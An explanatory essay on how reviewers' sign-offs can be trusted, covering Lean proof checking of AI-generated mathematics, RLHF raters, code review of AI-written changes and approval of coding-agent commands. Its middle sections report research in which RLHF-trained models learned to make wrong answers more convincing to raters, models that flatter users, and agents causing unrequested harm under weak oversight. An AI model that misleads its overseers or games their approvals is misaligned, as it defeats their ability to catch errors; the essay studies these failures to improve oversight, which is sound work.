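Mathematicians don't always have to trust a reviewer, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. By contrast, a patient whose insurer refuses a claim can't tell whether the doctor who signed the refusal opened the file. Comparing the computer's check with a mathematician's endorsement shows which parts of a reviewer's job still need a person.

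### What a proof checker verifies

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps, the definitions and a few basic axioms. The kernel applies the same test to every step, however long the proof is, and if any step fails, the proof does not compile.

The kernel can also have bugs. In August 2026 Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published a postmortem on a "soundness" bug, which is a kind that could let a false theorem through. A presentation from Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels written in different programming languages. They are unlikely to share a bug, so a bad proof that one kernel accepts will probably fail in another.

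A proof can also assume its conclusion, or something equivalent to it, by adding an extra axiom. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package directory, guards against this. The user supplies the theorem in one file, the proof in another, and a list of permitted axioms, and can have a second kernel repeat the check.

These precautions make it very likely that the formal statement is true, but it may not mean what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by a mathematician who works with Lean, gives a two-line example. The code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, though Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

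People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because Lean cannot detect that it claims too little. If the code covered only exponents divisible by four, Lean would accept a correct proof of that case, which Fermat himself settled in the 17th century.

Reading the statement can be hard work. In October 2026 the company Axiom released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. Xena reports that about 5,600 lines contain the crucial definitions. Its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the 26 exceptions that fit no general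 pattern.

Xena considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left one of the groups off the list, the theorem would be false and the agents could not have proved it. But a definition that let in too many groups would have made the theorem easier to prove.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

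About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Lean catches errors like the wrong sign that led to the withdrawals, but because all three came from that one mistake, they are only weak evidence that the code protected the manuscripts that had it. Even if the code made no difference, a single mistake would have had about a 55% chance of falling among the manuscripts without it.

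The three withdrawals also don't establish an error rate, because they reflect only the errors somebody found within a day, and few people can check a research paper that fast. Spending two days on each of the 722 manuscripts would take one expert about six years of full-time work.

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The reliability of the manuscripts without code therefore depends heavily on how well the company sorted successes from failures. If the model wrote convincing but wrong proofs for 1,000 problems and the sorting let 2% through, 20 of the 372 published results, about 5%, would be wrong.

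Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that for around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, but a reader who saw the two together could easily assume that Lean had checked the conjecture.

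In mid-November, many of the manuscripts with code still needed basic tests, such as comparing the formal statement with the paper's. Xena reported no reason to expect failures, but nobody had yet run the tests systematically.

### Five experts and the Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI tried a different approach on October 26, when it announced three more results and asked outside experts to help researchers in the relevant fields understand them. One result concerned quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force that holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have calculated with such theories for decades without a proof that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four-dimensional spacetime.

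OpenAI's model supplied that proof for the "pure" theory, which includes the carriers of the force but not the quarks they act on. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The other half is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap," meaning roughly that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

Five physicists and mathematicians formed a committee to examine the proof: Michael Douglas, David Gross (the chair), Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. They were well qualified to judge what the theorem needed to state, partly because Jaffe had written the official description of the prize problem, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, with Witten.

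Lean had already checked the logic, so the committee did not set out to reread every step. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a series of public statements, explains that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." On November 3 Douglas and colleagues wrote that they were comparing the formal definitions and statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean version with the model's informal proof.

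This showed that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory the model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The proof was valid, and more computing power would not have exposed the weakness. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the formal theorem falls short of the announced one. Learning that the proof compiled in Lean would not change that estimate. If the experts would approve 20% of inadequate theorems and 98% of adequate ones, their approval would reduce it to about 5%. Expert approval could therefore lower a risk that a check in Lean could not, but the experts had to understand the physics to judge the theorem.

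They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relied on. Lean cannot detect this, because citations don't affect whether a proof is valid. OpenAI had already been criticized over credit. In August, it told Scientific American (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026) that it took responsibility for the correctness of an earlier set of results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. Its critics disputed that it was meeting those standards.

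### Whether to publish before checking

The committee kept the proof private while it worked, and many mathematicians objected. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) describes the pressure to publish. The committee released the Lean version on November 10, with part of the proof still missing (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*). The informal proof ran to 1,147 pages.

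Douglas and colleagues defend a short, fixed hold because it lets a group like theirs publish a proof together with an explanation of what it does and does not prove. They compare it to the few days that moderators of the preprint server arXiv take to review submissions. The too-weak theorem is a good argument for their view, since early readers might have seen "checked in Lean" and looked no further.

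But OpenAI had already announced the result on October 26, so the hold delayed only the evidence, by 15 days. During that time, outsiders could only trust the company or wait for the committee. A hold would be easier to defend if the company waited until it ended to announce the result.

Open checking can also be fast. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on November 20. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled its 17 million lines and that volunteer mathematicians certified it within a day.

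The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case for open checking. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which human experts check carefully, already had a short definition of the hypothesis, so the volunteers had much less to interpret than the Yang–Mills committee. Dozens of successful compilations guard against a faulty computer or a false report, but not against a statement that is too weak, because its proof will compile on every machine.

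On November 25 the committee stopped holding proofs back, at least until physicists have discussed the matter openly. Its members had decided that the same group should not both set and apply such a policy. They released all of OpenAI's remaining material, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems they already knew of. They wrote that the release was "not an endorsement of this material." Some readers may still trust a proof more because it is on the committee's page, but they can see from the label that nobody there has vouched for it.

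### What a reader without the expertise can infer

Most people who hear about an AI proof will never read the theorem, let alone the code. They see a company's announcement, perhaps a famous name, and sometimes a mention of Lean.

An announcement is some evidence for a result, since a company that repeatedly claims false results will lose credibility. But announcements tend to present results at their most impressive. OpenAI had earlier told reporters that a model had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that the published proof made a narrower claim than the announcement. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the October 26 results as "new discoveries" but described the manuscripts as "raw research data." A reader who saw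 only the headline would miss the second description.

A mathematician may praise the importance of a result, the elegance of an idea or the correctness of a proof, but only the last vouches for the proof. "This would be a great theorem" and "I have read the proof and believe it" can look much alike after a news story shortens them. Source credibility adds to the confusion, because readers give both statements the same extra weight when they come from a Fields medalist.

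Famous mathematicians are sometimes named in connection with proofs they have not reviewed. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which introduced the 722 manuscripts, says the company took advice from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The group's nine members include the Fields medalists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. The members are unpaid and have no power over the company's decisions. Their stated task was to advise on how to release the results, and they did not present themselves as referees.

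Mathematicians advising OpenAI were careful in describing its release, which they called "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). But readers who learn that three Fields medalists advised the company may well assume that the medalists believed the proofs, although advice about publishing a manuscript is almost no evidence that its plus and minus signs are right.

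| What the reader learns | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A company announces a proof | The company believes it has one | Whether the proof is valid, and what it proves |
| A mathematician praises the result | The result would matter if true | Whether the mathematician checked the proof |
| The paper comes with Lean code | Someone has formalized part of the work | Whether the code covers the main theorem, and whether it compiles |
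| Independent people have compiled the proof and checked its axioms | The formal statement is almost certainly true | Whether it means what the paper claims |
| Named experts have also compared the statement with the claim | The announced theorem is very probably true | Whether the result matters, and who deserves credit |

The checks in the last two rows together justify a lot of confidence, even for a reader who understands none of the mathematics, but the reader has to know who did each one. Xena's author set a good example when Anthropic asked him to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines, and he told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which he compiled the proof. Few readers would have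 noticed if he had praised the project without running the code.

### Authors who must explain their papers on video

Before language models, a difficult proof was good evidence that its author understood it, since few people could have written one otherwise. Now someone can put their name to a correct proof that they couldn't explain to a colleague. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't show whether the person who submitted it understands it.

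The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to its 2027 conference to include a video in which an author explains the work. Its program committee justifies the requirement in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), arguing that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, which appear publicly under their names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

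The video makes it harder for an author to sign without understanding the proof. An author who knows the proof can explain it fairly quickly, but one who doesn't must learn it or risk embarrassment in front of colleagues. The video also gives the audience something to judge, unlike a lawyer's signature, which certifies that a reasonable inquiry took place but doesn't show it.

A determined author could get around this, since an AI can write a script as well as a proof and viewers can't question the author in a recording. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake. In *How Will We Judge?*, Lance Fortnow (2026) describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees test how well candidates understand their papers. The group also wants committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, which would leave more time for questions about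 each.

Reviewers will also need time to watch the videos. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous conferences. If every video lasted ten minutes, watching them all once would take about 278 hours. The rules clearly did not keep submissions down to their old level, though there might have been even more without the five-paper limit. The count doesn't show whether the authors understand their papers better.

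A good explanation does not make a proof correct. A mathematician could explain a paper's strategy clearly and sincerely, and a sign error in the proof might never come up. A video is better evidence that someone can answer questions about the work, correct it and say why it matters. A conference that also wants correct theorems still needs referees or a proof checker.

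## Raters and code reviewers whose approvals AI developers rely on

A proof checker can test every step of a formal proof, but no program can do the same for most of what a language model writes. AI companies therefore ask people to oversee a model by judging samples of its answers, and use these judgments to train the model and to decide whether a new version is better than the last. Engineers also act as overseers when they approve code that AI agents have written.

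Approvals used in training also change the AI, so a rater who approves a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give similar answers. The bankers who let bad loan advice through did not change the AI that produced it.

### How a rater's choice trains a model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually works like this:

1. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
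2. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The company needs a reward model because the third step uses far more answers than people could rate. In a common version, the scores are fitted to the raters' choices with this formula:

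chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If raters prefer A three times out of four, A's score should be about 1.1 higher than B's. The formula doesn't account for which answer is correct. If A is wrong but better written, and most raters miss the mistake, training makes answers like A more likely, just as it would if A were right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether people approve it, and whether the reward model predicts that they will. A company wants correct answers, but it trains the model on the reward model's predictions of approval.

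Suppose a model is right with probability p, and raters approve a share c of its right answers and a share f of its wrong ones (their false-pass rate). Then

approval rate = pc + (1 − p)f

Training can raise this rate by making more answers right or by making wrong answers more convincing. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers, in which only the false-pass rate changes:

| | Before training | After training |
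|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 600 |
| Right answers approved | 540 | 540 |
| Wrong answers approved | 160 | 260 |
| Approval rate | 70% | 80% |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 23% | 33% |

The model is no more accurate than before. But an overseer who assumed raters still passed 40% of wrong answers would conclude from the new approval rate that accuracy had risen from 60% to 80%.

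These raters reject a tenth of right answers, so a model that corrects a wrong answer they would have rejected gains 0.9 approvals on average. Making the wrong answer convincing enough to pass gains one approval. Because the rewards are almost the same, training tends to produce whichever change is easier. On questions the model cannot answer, it can gain approval only by becoming more convincing.

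### What training did to raters' false-pass rates

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known right answers. In one, a small language model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), picked one of two answers to a question about it and wrote an argument for that answer. In the other, a small model wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems.

The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model based on ratings of similar answers and once with a reward model based on chatbot users' general preferences. For programming, they used a simple automatic check designed to resemble how people tested the programs.

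They then had people judge the models' answers from before and after this training, on 250 questions per task, without telling them which were which. For the reading task they hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

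| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, automatic check | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. The false-pass rates cover only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the change. With the reward based on similar answers, raters' error rate on the reading answers rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

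The raters had not become lazy, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones. But three minutes was very little time for a passage of 5,000 tokens, which is perhaps 3,700 words and would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Raters with an hour per answer would probably have caught many more errors. However, Wen and colleagues point out that companies often use feedback from anonymous, untrained people who may spend only a minute on each judgment.

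A company might check its raters by seeing whether they agree with one another. In the programming task, different people's judgments had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the programs' actual correctness. People can agree because they miss the same errors, so agreement would have made these raters look more reliable than they were.

### How far the result still holds

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) had planned to build on the experiment but found serious problems in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward models for the reading task scored arguments about a story without being given the story. The training program also cut short the passages given to the language model, and in about 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question.

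In the formula, c and f are almost equal when a reward model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, so the language model gains almost nothing by becoming more accurate. The original paper's first author defended the missing passages, arguing that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the full story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help working out which answer was right.

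The researchers repeated the reading experiment that used general preferences, but gave both models the full passages. They also switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely rose above chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the missing text.

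This weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, though the critics repeated only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human raters. They also found that the programming setup cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, but did not test how much this mattered. The original raters did approve more wrong answers after the models were trained. The experiment best supports a narrower conclusion, that training can make a model's errors harder to catch if the model can earn approval but has little chance of being right.

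Chandna and colleagues acknowledge the general risk, saying that training on feedback from users, as opposed to paid raters, has already led to misleading behavior in commercial systems. Users may be especially poor judges of their own conversations. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. It also cites a study of real conversations with Claude in which people favorably rated exchanges that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality.

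The original experiment and its critique both support giving whoever scores an answer enough information to judge it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. Companies can reward correctness in mathematics and some code, but not in advice on a difficult family decision. Replacing the raters with another AI saves money, but an AI trained on people's approvals may have learned their mistakes too.

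### Twice as many code changes to review

Software companies have long relied on programmers to approve each other's work. A programmer submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code, and another programmer usually reviews it before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to these reviews at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI, measured in merged pull requests per engineer.

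The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Some of the increase may have had other causes. By comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.5.

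The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. It handled the difference mainly by having AI tools do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
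| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests without human review grew faster than their share, because the total was also growing. At the start, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. If the growth in volume covers the same period, those 100 grew to 310, and about 99 of them were unreviewed, nine times as many as at the start.

The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval does not prove that a reviewer was careless, since a good change may need no comment, but it is very unlikely that nearly all the extra code needed no discussion.

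Unreviewed code is common elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source projects from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of it. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused most of it. An AI company that relies on code review to supervise its own research would therefore learn more from checking its most active contributors' work than from its average review rate.

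### What reverted changes can reveal

At He and colleagues' company, the number of reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) per developer rose, but more slowly than the number of pull requests, so the share of reverts did not increase. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

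It is weaker evidence that the remaining reviews were good enough. A faulty change leads to a revert only if the reviewer lets it through, someone later notices the fault and traces it to that change, and the team decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. So, roughly,

reverts per change = share of changes with faults × false-pass rate × share of merged faults that lead to a revert

Several combinations give the same answer. The table shows three invented cases, each with 1,000 proposed changes:

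| | Faulty changes | False-pass rate | Faults merged | Share of these reverted | Reverts | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 40% | 40 | 25% | 10 | 30 |
| AI writes better code | 50 | 80% | 40 | 25% | 10 | 30 |
| People notice fewer faults | 100 | 80% | 80 | 12.5% | 10 | 70 |

In both cases with AI, reviewers miss twice the share of faults they missed before, yet the number of reverts stays at 10. A manager who saw only the reverts could not tell whether better code had made up for the weaker review, as in one case, or more than twice as many faults remained in the product, as in the other.

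Because reverts come later than the changes they undo, the revert share also looks lower when output is growing. If 2% of one month's 1,000 changes are reverted the next month, when there are 1,100 changes, the revert share is only 1.8%. Some faults take years to appear, and code that works but is hard to maintain may never be reverted.

Reverts are still useful for detecting serious failures. If reviewers had started approving large amounts of code that immediately broke the product, customers would have complained and the company would probably have reverted many of the changes. He and colleagues also found that bug-fix pull requests grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. Without records of what each fix repaired, they could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced.

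### What reviewers say they want before approving

Code reviewers say they are more suspicious of AI's work than of a colleague's. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. For AI-written changes, 64.9% reported lower initial trust, 24.3% the same and 10.9% higher. Most respondents were experienced with AI-written changes, and nearly half had reviewed more than 40.

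They also wanted different evidence before approving. The researchers asked what most often convinced them that they had checked a change enough:

| Most common reason to approve | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| I can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| The explanation is convincing | 15.9% | 8.8% |

Reviewers were more likely to run or inspect tests of AI-written code, but less likely to treat them as sufficient. If an AI misinterprets a task, its code and its tests can contain the same mistake, so passing those tests is not an independent check. A reviewer who works through the critical cases relies much less on the AI's interpretation, although this takes time.

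If part of an AI-written change remained uncertain, 43.9% of reviewers said they would block it until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for a colleague's change. When reviewing a colleague's code, 77.9% considered the author's track record. The most common substitute for AI-written code was the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, but that person may not understand the code well enough to answer questions about it.

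If reviewers did all this, their approvals would deserve considerable trust, though blocking more changes could delay many good ones. But the survey measured what people said they did, and records of actual reviews are less reassuring. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Among these pull requests, those from people with no established responsibility for the code were approved faster than those from core members, whereas core members got faster approval for work done without AI.

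Suspicion may not help reviewers find errors either. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labeled as written by a person or by an AI. The label had no detectable effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Making revisions smaller and simpler may therefore improve reviewers' accuracy more than a label that makes them wary.

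### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem will grow because using AI agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. An agent can carry out many steps by itself, such as reading files, running commands and editing code, and it produces text and actions faster than its user can follow. The user has to approve one step after another while also wanting to get the task done, and pays less attention after many harmless requests.

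Over months, the user also does less of the underlying work and may lose the skill to recognize a bad step, a problem Mitchell and colleagues summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer." The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, explaining that operators get less practice for a machine's rare failures as it handles more of the work.

If a company trains its agent by treating users' approvals as a sign that it did well, hurried approvals will reward plans that are easy to skim and summaries that sound confident, which make later approvals even more hurried. One proposal is to check approvals against independent measures of how well people are overseeing the agent before using those approvals in training.

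People may learn to oversee agents, as they learned to judge search results. One counterargument is that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks permission to act, so the user must keep track of a plan that is still unfolding. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it, and some seem to be trying. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers did little monitoring while an agent worked, but did part of their oversight in advance, through how they set it up.

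Evidence from code review supports part of the argument. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people had more to review than they could handle, and approvals without comments increased, much as Mitchell and colleagues would predict. But the typical reviewer commented on as many changes each month as before. Reviewers also commented slightly more on AI-written changes than on other changes of similar size by the same author, and the AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. This looks more like a shortage of reviewers than a loss of skill.

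None of these code studies measured whether individual reviewers became worse at finding errors, which would require giving the same people comparable faulty code before and after months of working with agents. The weakest reviewers may also be people who never learned the skill. Among the scientists O'Brien and colleagues surveyed, less experienced programmers had more confidence in the AI than in themselves, while more experienced ones had more confidence in themselves. If fewer people at a company learn to program without AI, it could eventually run short of capable reviewers even if its current ones keep their skills.

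### How often people approve an agent's requests

The best data on declining attention come from coding agents, which often ask users for permission before running a command that could delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of these requests.

Like other approval rates, this one is ambiguous, because most requests were probably safe. So Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each coding session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that did no damage if approved. 143 testers rejected it, which gives a false-pass rate of 86.4%.

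If real users approved dangerous commands at that rate and safe ones 97% of the time, their approval would reduce the odds that a command was dangerous by only about 11%. If one in 1,000 commands was dangerous before review, about one in 1,100 approved commands would be dangerous. A manager who treated human approval of every command as a strong safeguard would greatly overestimate the protection it gave.

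Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Repeated approvals may have made them less attentive, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. The drop happened within single sessions, so it provides little evidence about long-term loss of skill.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and people may be more careful in their real work. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups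 may have been doing different kinds of tasks.

Many users had already stopped reviewing each command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about certain commands. If no commands were rejected in such a session, an overseer can't conclude that a person considered every command acceptable.

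Users were much more willing to reject a plan for the whole task, and turned down 39% of the plans the agent showed them. Some rejections must have been matters of taste, and the figure does not show how many bad plans people caught. But a plan gives users a decision they understand and care about, before the agent has done the work, while a single command mid-task may mean little to them.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Asking them to review less often could help them pay attention when it matters, but it also gives them less practice, a problem Bainbridge identified in 1983.

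## Review procedures that make a sign-off informative

Anthropic could tell how many dangerous commands its testers approved because it had planted those commands itself. Any organization that uses reviewers can do the same by mixing outputs with known errors into a reviewer's normal work, counting how many the reviewer approves, and removing them before anyone relies on them.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

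Suppose a reviewer approves 20 of 100 planted errors. Her estimated false-pass rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result) of roughly 13% to 29%. If she approves 4 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is the same, but the interval runs from about 8% to 42%, which is too wide to distinguish a careful reviewer from a rather poor one.

A reviewer's rejection rate is easier to measure than her false-pass rate, the share of wrong outputs she approves, but it doesn't show whether the outputs she rejected were wrong. The false-pass rate isn't enough by itself either, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a false-pass rate of zero. An audit should therefore also include outputs known to be right. If a reviewer approves 20% of wrong outputs and 25% of right ones, her approval reduces the odds of an error by only a fifth.

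The planted errors must also resemble the AI's real ones, because people are better at finding some errors than others. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, 63% of participants noticed an expired drug and 55% noticed that the patient had a documented allergy. Physicians were more likely than others to spot the allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were more diligent about expiry dates.

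Such differences can make an audit badly misleading. Suppose a legal reviewer misses 10% of invented cases and 70% of real cases that a brief misdescribes. If 80 of 100 planted errors are invented cases and 20 are misdescriptions, she will miss 22% of them. If the AI's real errors are 20% invented cases and 80% misdescriptions, she will miss 58% of them. The most realistic errors to plant are ones the AI has made. But an organization knows only about the errors somebody caught, so its collection will contain too few of the ones that are hardest to catch.

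Reviewers' accuracy also depends on how often they encounter errors. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes the low-prevalence effect, in which people searching for something rare often miss it. Airports respond by inserting fake threats into X-ray images of baggage, which gives screeners more practice at finding them. Planted errors could keep reviewers of AI outputs alert in the same way, but a short, intensive audit would overstate their usual performance. If an AI errs once in 200 outputs and an auditor adds 100 erroneous outputs to 1,000 ordinary ones, the reviewer sees errors about 19 times as often as usual.

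Planting errors at a low, steady rate avoids this problem but takes longer. If planted errors make up 1% of a reviewer's work, she has to review 10,000 outputs to see 100 of them. An organization could pool results from many reviewers, but the audience would then learn only how reliable its reviews are in general, not how reliable the person who signed this output is. An organization that publishes its results also has a reason to plant easy errors, so someone with no stake in the results should choose them.

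### Adding a second reviewer

An audit may show that one reviewer is not enough. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, and an output needs approval from both. If they work independently, they will both miss 4% of errors. If the second copies the first half the time, they will both miss 12%. In general, if each has a false-pass rate f and the second copies the first in a share k of cases, then

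share of errors both miss = f × [k + (1 − k)f]

Reviewers who never copy each other can still miss the same errors. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and half are subtle, and each of two reviewers catches every obvious error but misses 40% of the subtle ones. Each then misses 20% of all errors. Both miss 16% of the subtle errors (40% of 40%), or 8% of all errors, which is twice the 4% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. A second reviewer with different training or sources would therefore help more than one who finds the same errors difficult.

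Hospitals have long used double checks, often asking two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, whose simulated shifts included 640 chances to catch a planted error. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs told to check separately caught 77.7%. Two fully independent checks would have caught about 89%.

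The result is close to what the formula predicts if the second nurse copied the first nurse half the time, but the researchers found signs of another cause. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Double-checking brought no detectable benefit for these nurses, but for more experienced nurses it raised the share of errors caught from 63.2% to 82.5%. Double-checking a set of medicines took about five minutes longer than a single check.

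Some hospitals may lose little by dropping mandatory double checks for high-risk drugs. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* describes an evaluation that followed 4,417 children for 40 months after such checks ended and found no increase in errors. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* argues for using double checks selectively and notes that many staff see them mainly as a way to share responsibility, which may make them less effective.

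### Why people check less when someone else is checking

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey studied it in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, in which 36 people operated a simulated chemical plant. Their work included cross-checking a highly reliable automated process. Two people who shared this job did no more cross-checking between them than one person did alone.

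*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports similar experiments in which people who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even the pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. But when participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they did about as well as people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were better than one person's. A planted-error audit could supply that feedback if it scored each reviewer separately.

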